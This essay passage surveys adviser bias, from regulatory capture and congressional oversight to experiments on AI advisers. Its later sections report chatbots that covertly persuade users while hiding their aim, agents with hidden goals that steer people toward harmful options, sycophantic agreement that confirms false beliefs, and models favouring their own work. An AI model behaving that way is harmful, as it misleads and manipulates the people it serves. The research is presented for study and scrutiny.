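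But a fire alarm works only if the victims notice the harm, know whom to blame and have the means to complain. If eight of the ten decisions hurt large companies and two slightly raise the risk of cancer for millions of people, the committee may hear about only the eight. An agency that learns this can drift fairly safely in ways that hurt the public, though not in ways that hurt industry. The committee must also decide whether to believe a complaint, since a company with a grievance is itself a biased adviser.

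Congressional oversight seems to have some effect. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein studied more than 14,000 problems in federal agencies and found that those Congress discussed at a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur. Some of that difference could reflect the kinds of problems committees chose to discuss. Feinstein also argues that hearings work only if agencies believe Congress might legislate. Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* cites research suggesting that Congress loses influence to the White House as more committees become involved. About 90 committees and subcommittees have overseen that department.

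### Biased officials under central review

Presidents often appoint agency heads with stronger views than their own, then have someone else check the appointees' work. President Obama chose a self-described environmentalist to head the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which proposed a much stricter limit on ozone in January 2010. In September 2011, the White House office that reviews regulations (OIRA), whose head Obama had also appointed, blocked the proposal.

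*Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* (Bubb and Warren, 2012) argues that a president can get officials to work harder by appointing people who care more about clean air than she does. Finding a new pollution problem takes effort, and these officials will put in more of it. Suppose a problem is worth 100 to the president if the agency finds it and regulates it exactly as she would. An official who shares her views finds 40% of such problems, so she can expect an average value of 40 per problem.

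Now suppose she appoints someone who gives the benefits of regulation 50% more weight. In the model, he sets standards 50% stricter than she would like, and each regulation is then worth only 75 to her. But he also gains more from regulating. If his success rate rises in proportion to that gain, he finds 90% of the problems, and she can expect 67.5. If a reviewer who shares her views corrects his standards, the appointee gains less from regulating, so he works a little less and finds 80% of the problems. Each regulation is now worth the full 100 to her, so she can expect 80.

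The reviewer can fit a regulation to the problem only if it has the facts, and Bubb and Warren warn that an agency may withhold them from a reviewer whose views are too far from its own. The arrangement also makes policy swing more widely when a new president takes office. Bubb and Warren offer their model as a possible explanation and do not test it against others, such as a president's wish to reward supporters.

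The appointee has to rely on experts too. Bubb and Warren cite Terry Moe and Scott Wilson's argument that political appointees know less than their career staff, who gradually win them over to the agency's point of view. If so, a president who puts a loyal ally in charge of an agency may find after a year or two that the ally is lobbying for it.

### The case that politicians stay in charge

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a long dispute between scholars who assume that experts will systematically mislead legislators and others who assume that oversight is enough to prevent it. The best-known evidence that politicians control agencies comes from an agency that many people thought was out of control.

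In the 1970s, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued oil and cereal companies, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. In 1979, Congress held angry hearings and began to cut back the agency's powers. The press described the FTC as a runaway agency that Congress had finally brought under control. In 1982, Weingast and Moran argued in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that the FTC had been doing what the responsible Senate subcommittee wanted, until the subcommittee's membership changed.

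Most of the rules that caused the trouble had begun in Congress or followed pressure from it. As late as 1977, Congress was criticising the FTC for being too slow. The FTC's chairman from that year had been chief of staff of the Senate committee that drafted many of the agency's laws. But the leading consumer activists had just left the subcommittee, and four of its six members in 1977 were new.

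Weingast and Moran measured senators' views using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These scores alone correctly predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26, while the Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC had many cases under way and could not change course so quickly. On this account, the new committee used the hearings to reverse the old committee's policies.

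The FTC's earlier caseload also followed the subcommittee's views. From 1964 to 1976, when the subcommittee's score was higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer law, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses. By the test for capture, this suggests that the principal's goals mattered.

If Weingast and Moran are right, a lack of visible oversight is weak evidence that Congress has lost control of an agency. A committee can control an agency through its budget, its appointments and regular informal contact between staff. Hearings are a punishment, and Congress needs to hold fewer of them when an agency fears them more.

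Critics replied that the data did not show that much congressional control. Muris (1986), a former senior FTC official, disputed its extent in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission*. Terry Moe argued in 1987 that the theory of congressional dominance neglected presidents and the agencies themselves. Bubb and Warren, for instance, attribute the FTC's revival to President Nixon and his appointees. The statistics cover only 13 years, and the Truth-in-Lending Act took effect in 1969, so the share of cases brought under it could have risen alongside the subcommittee's scores for unrelated reasons.

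A broader study supports the claim that politicians influence agencies, though not mainly through committees. In 1991, Dan Wood and Richard Waterman examined the output of seven federal agencies around the start of the Reagan presidency and found that all seven responded to political pressure. Appointments had the most effect, ahead of budgets, legislation and signals from Congress.

Weingast and Moran also concede that a subcommittee may not represent Congress. An agency that obeys a few senators is under political control, but it may not do what most voters and legislators want. A committee can also hardly control what it does not know about. The senators could count the cases the FTC brought under each law, but they would have found it much harder to judge the cases its staff had decided not to pursue.

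### Swamping the agency

An agency that knows less than the companies it regulates has the same problem with them that its political masters have with it. Weber thought only private firms had more expertise than officials, because a firm loses money when it gets its facts wrong, while an official who publishes a wrong statistic usually does not.

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that firms can gain control over a regulation by giving the agency too much information. American law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives on a proposed rule, and sets almost no limit on how long or technical comments can be. An agency that overlooks a serious objection risks losing in court. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to send in thousands of pages, which the agency is pushed to answer in equal detail.

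As the file grows, groups with little money can no longer afford experts to read it, so they drop out. The agency then hears mostly from industry, and its overstretched staff may concede points they don't have time to contest, even if nobody bribes or persuades them. Wagner says this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

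So the comment procedure that helps politicians detect drift can also help industry gain control. Bagley argues more generally in *The Procedure Fetish* that procedural rules discourage capture less directly than lawyers tend to assume. Wagner would keep the procedure but give participants reasons to be brief. Courts could also defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has taken part.

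In a 2011 study, *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined about 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Industry supplied roughly four-fifths of the comments, and public-interest groups commented on only about half of the rules. Most of the significant changes the EPA made after receiving comments weakened the rules. In a 2006 study of 30 rules from several agencies, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules more than other comments did.

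Both studies show that industry takes part more and often gets its way. They are weaker evidence that industry succeeds because it takes part more, since companies may have known more about what their factories could do. An agency that relaxes a rule after learning that it is unworkable has benefited from the advice.

### Thinking like the industry

James Kwak described a less visible route to capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). Regulators may come to share an industry's worldview and sincerely believe that its preferred policy is good for the public. Kwak suggests this happens because people more readily adopt the views of those they see as members of their own group, those with higher status, and those they know socially. Before the 2008 crisis, American financial regulators had often studied the same subjects as bankers, sometimes at the same universities, and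 many admired the bankers' sophistication.

This kind of influence is hard to detect because the regulator is sincere. It is also hard to prove, because a regulator who agrees with an industry may have been convinced by good arguments. Many economists with no ties to banks shared the regulators' confidence in financial markets. Kwak acknowledges that the evidence from the crisis also fits other explanations, including ordinary lobbying.

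Dennis Veltrop and Jakob de Haan tested part of the idea in a 2014 survey of Dutch financial supervisors. Those who had worked longer in the financial sector identified with it more strongly, and stronger identification went with worse performance as a supervisor. These results are consistent with cultural capture, but Veltrop and de Haan did not trace any policy to the supervisors' sympathies. There is less evidence for cultural capture than for industry's dominance of technical rulemaking.

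### What kept experts in check

Rulers have long used experts against one another. Weber describes how early modern princes set up councils of specialists and heard each expert's written opinion and the other members' views before deciding. This let them use expert knowledge without handing power to any single expert. Weber did not think one could say in general how well it worked. Competition also weakens a bureau in the budget models. Gill reports John Conybeare's argument that agencies offering similar services cannot charge the legislature as much as a monopolist can. But in another model Gill reviews, such agencies always gain by merging, and often by colluding, so a government that wants rivals has to keep them apart. The US Congress has its own audit and budget offices partly for this reason.

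Politicians' power over careers also helped them control officials. Weber thought a monarch's best protection was a steady supply of people who wanted promotion and could replace anyone who was difficult. Usually only officials with private wealth could risk defying him. This fits Wood and Waterman's finding that appointments were the strongest tool of control. The prospect of a job outside government may also make officials stricter. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcing the law, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. This runs against the expectation that officials go easy on future employers.

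Most officials also seem to do their jobs when nobody is watching. Weber wrote that a modern official owes loyalty to the purpose of the office, and accepts this duty in return for a secure living. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates studied American police officers, social workers and other public employees, and concluded that the employees' own attitudes and those of their colleagues affected how hard they worked much more than supervision did. These norms protect a government only while they match its goals. An environmental official devoted to clean air will work hard without supervision, but will also push for stricter rules than the president wants.

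The slowness of government also gave opponents of the EPA's ozone proposal plenty of time to object, since the proposal was public for about 20 months before the White House stopped it. But it hurt the FTC's new overseers, who inherited years of cases they did not want. Weber noted that princely councils were slow as well, because their members had to reconcile different interests and views. Rulers gave them up once better communications and more technical work required quicker decisions.

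## Experiments and field data on AI advisers

The public has had only about four years to learn how far to trust chatbots' advice, compared with the centuries ministers have had with their officials. Much of the evidence on chatbots' influence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign an AI's slant and leave the decision to a person. This is the first half of the test for capture, which varies the adviser's goals while keeping the principal's the same. Researchers can change a chatbot's goals by editing its instructions, which is much easier than finding an investment firm that happens to change its commissions.

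### Describing the options

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a Kindle book to receive afterwards. A fifth of the books in the catalogue, chosen at random, were sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

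| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

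The last column shows what share of the books participants named as promoted really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion counts as zero.

About 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book anyway, because the sponsored books were drawn at random. The persuading chatbot therefore changed the choice of at least 41% of its users. Putting sponsored books first made little difference on its own. The labels and warning lowered the rate of sponsored picks by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the chatbot hid its purpose, its success rate fell by a third, but very few users could then say what it had promoted.

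When the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, a similar share of every group, between 30% and 39%, kept the book. After participants learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about five percentage points among those who had talked to a persuading chatbot. But most participants preferred the dollar to the book, so they had little reason to resist persuasion.

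A chatbot with a hidden aim can also lead people to options that are clearly bad for them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical problems with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again. When the agent had a hidden reason to promote a harmful option, participants moved to a harmful one in 61% of financial cases and 42% of emotional ones, such as resolving a conflict. With a neutral agent, they did so in 13% of emotional cases and either 28% or 36% of financial ones (the paper reports both figures). The hidden aim therefore added at least 25 percentage points in financial cases.

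Sabour and colleagues also gave some agents a list of established psychological tactics, but this did not make harmful shifts more common. The tactics may even have aroused suspicion. In the financial problems, 29% of participants whose agent had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose agent had only the hidden aim. Most people in every group still called their agent helpful.

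Recommendations can have a similar effect on hiring. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

People follow an AI even when it contradicts their prejudices. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, about 190 participants picked traits to describe men and women, first alone and then with an AI recommender. The researchers randomly set the recommender to reinforce gender stereotypes, challenge them or do neither. Participants' choices became more stereotyped in the first case and reversed the usual stereotypes in the second. The effect was very large (a partial η² of 0.60, where 0.14 conventionally counts as large).

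### Supplying the arguments

An AI can also supply the reasons a person weighs. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays, some with an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favored one side. Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

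In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those with the slanted tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. People who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing moved less, so the information in the suggestions explains only part of the shift. Attitudes moved even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

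In the second experiment, 1,097 people had given their opinions weeks earlier on one of four issues, including the death penalty and fracking. Again, opinions moved towards the tool's side among people who used it, but not in the control group. Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the tool had influenced them. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade. The finding confirms an earlier result from the same line of research. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) reported that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it.

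Persuasion trials use open argument instead. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and a well-chosen prompt up to 27%. Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Someone who checked one or two claims could easily have missed the false ones.

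### Drawing up the shortlist

There is less evidence on how AI advisers influence decisions by choosing the options. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how people write with an opinionated assistant. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Their position was much like that of the client with three funds, who also liked the one she bought. The study suggests how an assistant might shape opinions by selecting ideas, but its design cannot establish that this one did.

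Employers increasingly let AI screen applicants before a person sees them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models prefer résumés they wrote to those written by people or other models, even when the content is equally good. In their simulations, applicants who used the employer's model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If a self-written résumé had a 10% chance of being shortlisted, one written by the employer's model would have about a 12% to 16% chance.

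No recruiter made a final choice in these simulations. A recruiter might favour the wrongly shortlisted applicants less than the model did, but could not hire anyone the model had left out. Similarly, Microsoft tested its diagnostic system and physicians separately, so the comparison does not show how a doctor would choose from the system's list of possible diagnoses.

The evidence is therefore strongest for the evaluation stage. In the bookshop experiment, the same books in the same positions sold far better when the chatbot had instructions to promote them. The order of the options hardly mattered, but being listed second is a much smaller handicap than being left out. To test omission properly, researchers would have to hide the best-suited book from half the participants and count how many looked for it.

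### Warnings and resistance

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before they wrote that the autocomplete tool was slanted, and told others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning, to work, has to appear beside the suggestions while people are writing.

Warnings have worked better elsewhere. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting. In the first, participants followed fewer incorrect recommendations when told how often the AI was wrong than when told how often it was right, although the two figures carry the same information.

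*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with mainstream economists about a policy. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds over three rounds. It was less persuasive if they had first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The warning therefore made people less receptive to what most economists consider the right answer. A warning lowers the weight people give to advice, which helps them only if they were giving it too much.

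These results may differ because a warning about a high error rate gives people a direct reason to disbelieve a diagnosis, whereas a "Sponsored" label reveals only a motive. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in their tasks and in how the AI influenced people.

People can resist a biased AI's advice even without being warned about it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a 2024 experiment, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer only 33% of the time. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may have helped them resist.

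Participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues also started with the best option and stayed with it more often on emotional questions (30% of cases) than on financial ones (13%). Data from ordinary use, however, suggest that people may not be safest from an AI's influence in their personal lives.

### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. It looks for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The rates for severe cases below are from Anthropic's summary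 of the research.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

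These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. A transcript shows what Claude wrote, but it rarely shows what the user cares about or did next. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about an illness. A doctor could use that position to override the patient's interests, but most don't.

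For the same reason, the researchers distinguish disempowerment from deference. A child who listens to a parent and an adult who takes a doctor's advice both defer, and both may be better off for it. Deference becomes disempowering only if it leads someone to believe falsehoods or to judge and act against their own values. Counting all deference as harm would have included clients who sensibly follow a better-informed adviser. The researchers also don't treat loss of skill as disempowering in itself, since someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS still controls where she goes.

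Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In about 1 in 5,600, a user had taken an action that did not fit their values. Typically, these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

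Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, at about 8%. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness and less than 1% for software development, the most common use. This is compatible with the finding that people resist more on emotional questions. In the experiment, an agent pushed people towards an option they had not asked for, whereas Claude's users typically asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer. In the belief cases, Claude most often agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, and rarely made things up.

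A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a rater could meet that standard while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones. The data also cover only one company's product. They treat each conversation separately, so they cannot show a user becoming more dependent over several months.

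These figures also don't measure how often capture occurs. Nobody varied Claude's goals to see whether users' decisions changed, and an assistant that agrees with everything its user says is, in one sense, following the user's wishes. But if a chatbot agrees with a user who wrongly suspects her partner of lying, she may end a relationship she would have kept if she had known the truth.

### Where the bias comes from

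The experimenters wrote a bias into their chatbots' instructions. In ordinary use, an AI adviser can be biased without such instructions or a goal of its own.

Users' approval may be one source of these distortions, because developers train models partly on which answers people prefer. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was below average when users had apparently acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, but above average when they had apparently come to believe something false, probably because they did not know it was false.

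So a developer that trained directly on these ratings could reward the conversations most likely to mislead. Moderate and severe cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

They also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people would like. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, such as a request for a moral verdict, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. So the model did not filter out such answers, though it did not favor them as strongly as the raw ratings might have.

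A bias towards approval is harder to correct for than one created by a commission. In the cheap-talk benchmark, the bias always pushed reports in the same direction, so a receiver could subtract the same eight points from each one. An assistant that tells people what they hope to hear shifts its reports up for optimists and down for pessimists, so users would have to know their own hopes to correct for it.

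Developers and advertisers can also add a bias on purpose, as the bookshop experiment did by instructing chatbots to promote certain titles. The five models showed no significant differences in how well they sold sponsored books, so switching to another model with the same sponsor would probably not have protected a shopper. Other biases may be unintended. *BiasLab* found that language models lean consistently to one side on workplace questions such as remote work. Every model it tested favoured the use of AI in hiring, so a chatbot's opinion is not a reliable guide to whether an employer should buy an AI hiring tool.

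Models also favour their own work, as they did with the résumés. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this preference and could strengthen it.

A model's preference for its own work does more harm when people do the job better than the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would grade human work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If such a model favours its own work, it may rank its draft above a better one by a person. A manager who asks it to compare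 its draft with hers therefore learns much less when it picks its own than when it picks hers.

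## Competing advisers and independent information

A manager who suspects that her AI prefers its own draft can ask an AI from another company which draft is better. Public life relies heavily on the same remedy. In their slides *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica trace media ownership rules, free-speech law and adversarial trials to the long-held view that rival persuaders leave people better informed. Economists have since worked out when that view is correct.

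### Facts that an adviser can hide but not fake

Sometimes a client can verify anything her adviser shows her but cannot make him disclose what he knows. Suppose an auditor has given a fund a score from one to five. The client thinks each score is equally likely and will invest in proportion to the score she expects. The adviser has the auditor's report and wants her to invest as much as possible.

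If he kept quiet whatever the score, she would expect a three, so he would do better to show her a four or a five. She would then take silence to mean three or less and expect a two, so he would do better to show a three as well. Silence would now mean a one or a two, so he would also show a two. In the end he hides only a one, and she knows what his silence means. Economists call this unravelling, and it needs only one adviser. In the urn experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, senders who could withhold the truth but not lie came close to it.

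Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what the adviser wants. The client who saw three funds out of forty did not know that anything was missing, so she could not hold the adviser's silence against him. A client who draws no conclusion from silence would still expect a score of three when the actual score was one.

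A rival adviser can protect such a client. Suppose a second adviser has the same report but sells savings accounts, so he wants her to put as little as possible into the fund. The first adviser will show her any score above three, and the second will show her any score below three. If neither shows her a score, it is three, as she had guessed. But if both advisers earned commission on the fund, neither would show her a one or a two. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or badly informed decision-maker, though sufficiently opposed interests can make up for her lack of sophistication or information. In some other settings, she needs both competition and scepticism.

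### Rival investigations

Opposed interests also help when the advisers choose what to investigate. The prosecutor in the persuasion model wins 60 convictions in 100 cases, although only 30 defendants are guilty. Suppose a defence lawyer can also order tests. Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" report are innocent. The defence could order a test that proves the guilt of one guilty defendant and finds nothing on the other 59. Only 29 of those 59 are guilty, just under half, so the judge acquits all 59 and convicts one person.

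The prosecutor would respond by ordering another test. As long as the judge is unsure about any defendant, one side can gain from further testing, so the only stable outcome is that she learns the truth about everyone. She then convicts the 30 who are guilty and no one else.

The defence lawyer has this effect because he can add any test he likes. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show in *Competition in Persuasion* that competition can, in general, raise or lower the amount of information revealed. The result depends on whether each sender can, on his own, raise the receiver's information to any higher level the group could reach, whatever the others reveal. If each sender can, rivals never reveal less than they would if they colluded, regardless of their preferences.

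The condition fails if one adviser has an encrypted report and the other has the key. Even if both would like the client to read the report, each may keep quiet because he expects the other to do the same, which would make his own half useless. The condition can also fail for lack of money. A defence lawyer who cannot pay for tests adds little, like the public-interest groups that could not afford experts to read the industry's comments.

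In a laboratory study also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) compared a single sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. Together, the two senders revealed more than the single sender did.

### Advice that nobody can check

Two advisers can restrain each other even if neither can prove what they say. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn, the second of whom hears the first's advice. Suppose both advisers know the right share for a client to hold in the stock market. The first wants her to hold eight percentage points more than that, and the second wants eight points less.

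She can follow the first adviser's figure unless the second names one at least 16 points lower. A smaller correction would not be useful evidence, because the second adviser would want to make it even if the first had told the truth. If the right share is 40% and the first adviser says 48%, the second will say 32%, his own favourite, and she will accept it. The first adviser prefers 40% to 32%, so he tells the truth. The second would still like 32%, but she would ignore a correction of only eight points. The highest figure she would accept from him is 24%, which is no better for him than 40%.

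This rule does not work for shares below 16%, where the second adviser has no room for a large enough correction. There the first adviser can credibly say only that the share is below 16%, so the decision-maker chooses 8%. Even so, her expected loss is about 0.0003, compared with 0.026 when she had only the first adviser. Krishna and Morgan prove that experts who speak in turn can never reveal everything.

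They also find that a second expert doesn't help if both are biased in the same direction. If the true figure is 40% and both advisers want eight points more, the first can say 48% and the second will repeat it. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show that the client can learn the truth from such a pair if they report at the same time and she follows the lower figure. When one adviser says 40%, the other cannot push her higher by saying 48%, and neither wants her to go lower. But if the advisers can talk beforehand, they can agree to say 48%, and neither has a reason to break the agreement.

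Most decisions involve more than one quantity. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that in such decisions two advisers can generally reveal everything they know, however strongly they disagree with the decision-maker. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate this with a government budget divided among education, the military and health. A left-wing analyst wants to spend more on education than the policymaker does, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend more on the military. The policymaker bases military spending on the left-wing analyst's report and education spending on the right-wing analyst's, and gives the rest to health. The left-wing analyst therefore cannot affect the education budget and has no reason to misreport what the military needs.

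This arrangement can fail because spending cannot be negative. Suppose the left-wing analyst correctly reports that the military needs 60% of the budget, and the right-wing analyst claims that education needs 50%. The policymaker can tell that at least one report is false but not which one, and an analyst may gain from whatever she does next. Ambrus and Takahashi find that full revelation is impossible if the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, but remains possible if the biases are small relative to the range of possible budgets.

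*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested a simple version with two yes-or-no questions. Receivers identified the true state more often with two senders than with one. They did best, and followed the advice almost every time, when each sender could comment only on his own question. Lai and colleagues also describe a more complex experiment by Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson, in which senders exaggerated and usually revealed only part of the truth. A principal who can tell which questions each adviser has no stake in would do well to ask him only those.

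### Paying advocates to search

In these models of unverifiable advice, the advisers already know the facts. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to hire two one-sided advocates instead of one neutral investigator when someone still has to find the facts. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument in a form that is easy to put into numbers.

Suppose a client can move money into shares, move it out or do nothing. A search for reasons to buy takes effort worth €100 and succeeds 40% of the time, as does a search for reasons to sell. If both searches succeed, the reasons cancel out and she does nothing, just as she would if both had failed. She cannot enforce a contract that depends on the quality of the evidence, so she has to pay according to what she decides.

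An investigator who makes one search changes the decision-maker's mind 40% of the time, and one who makes both changes it 48% of the time. If she pays him for each change, the second search therefore adds little to his expected pay. She would have to offer €1,250 per change to make the second search worth his while, and would pay €600 on average for €200 worth of work. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no such payment would get him to make both, because the second search would not make a change any more likely.

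Two advocates cost the client much less. She offers one about €417 if she buys and the other the same amount if she sells. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time, when he finds something and his opponent does not, so he expects to earn €100, which just covers his effort. He earns nothing if he does not search. The client pays €200 on average for both searches.

The calculation assumes that advocates cannot hide or forge evidence, although their pay gives them a reason to. Beniers and colleagues add that an advocate may give up if his opponent finds something early, unless the client also pays him when she decides to take no action. The client can avoid some of this expense by having the advocates search one after the other, but she then waits longer or gets less information. In most European countries, for example, spending ministries first argue for larger budgets, and the finance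 ministry then looks for reasons to cut them.

### Shared mistakes

Advisers with no stake in the answer can still be wrong together. Suppose that each of *n* advisers makes errors with variance *σ*², and that the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

*σ*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Averaging the estimates of ten advisers reduces the variance to a tenth if their errors are independent, but only to 0.64*σ*² if the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.6. In the second case, if each adviser is typically off by 10 points, their average is typically off by 8. Even the average of an unlimited number of advisers would typically be off by 7.7. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the advisers share.

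Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On another set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

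Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

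More recent models show the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on open-ended maths problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so it understated how often they all fail together. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, but no way of choosing among the models' answers could have got those right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

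Choosing a second model from a different family seems to help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the answer is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, and 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activations. With one method of reading them, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). With another method, the rate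 was higher for different families (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). By the same calculation as above, halving both models' error rates at a correlation of 0.36 would reduce shared errors from 9.8% to 4.2%, so the second model's accuracy probably matters more to a user than who made it.

### Advisers who influence one another

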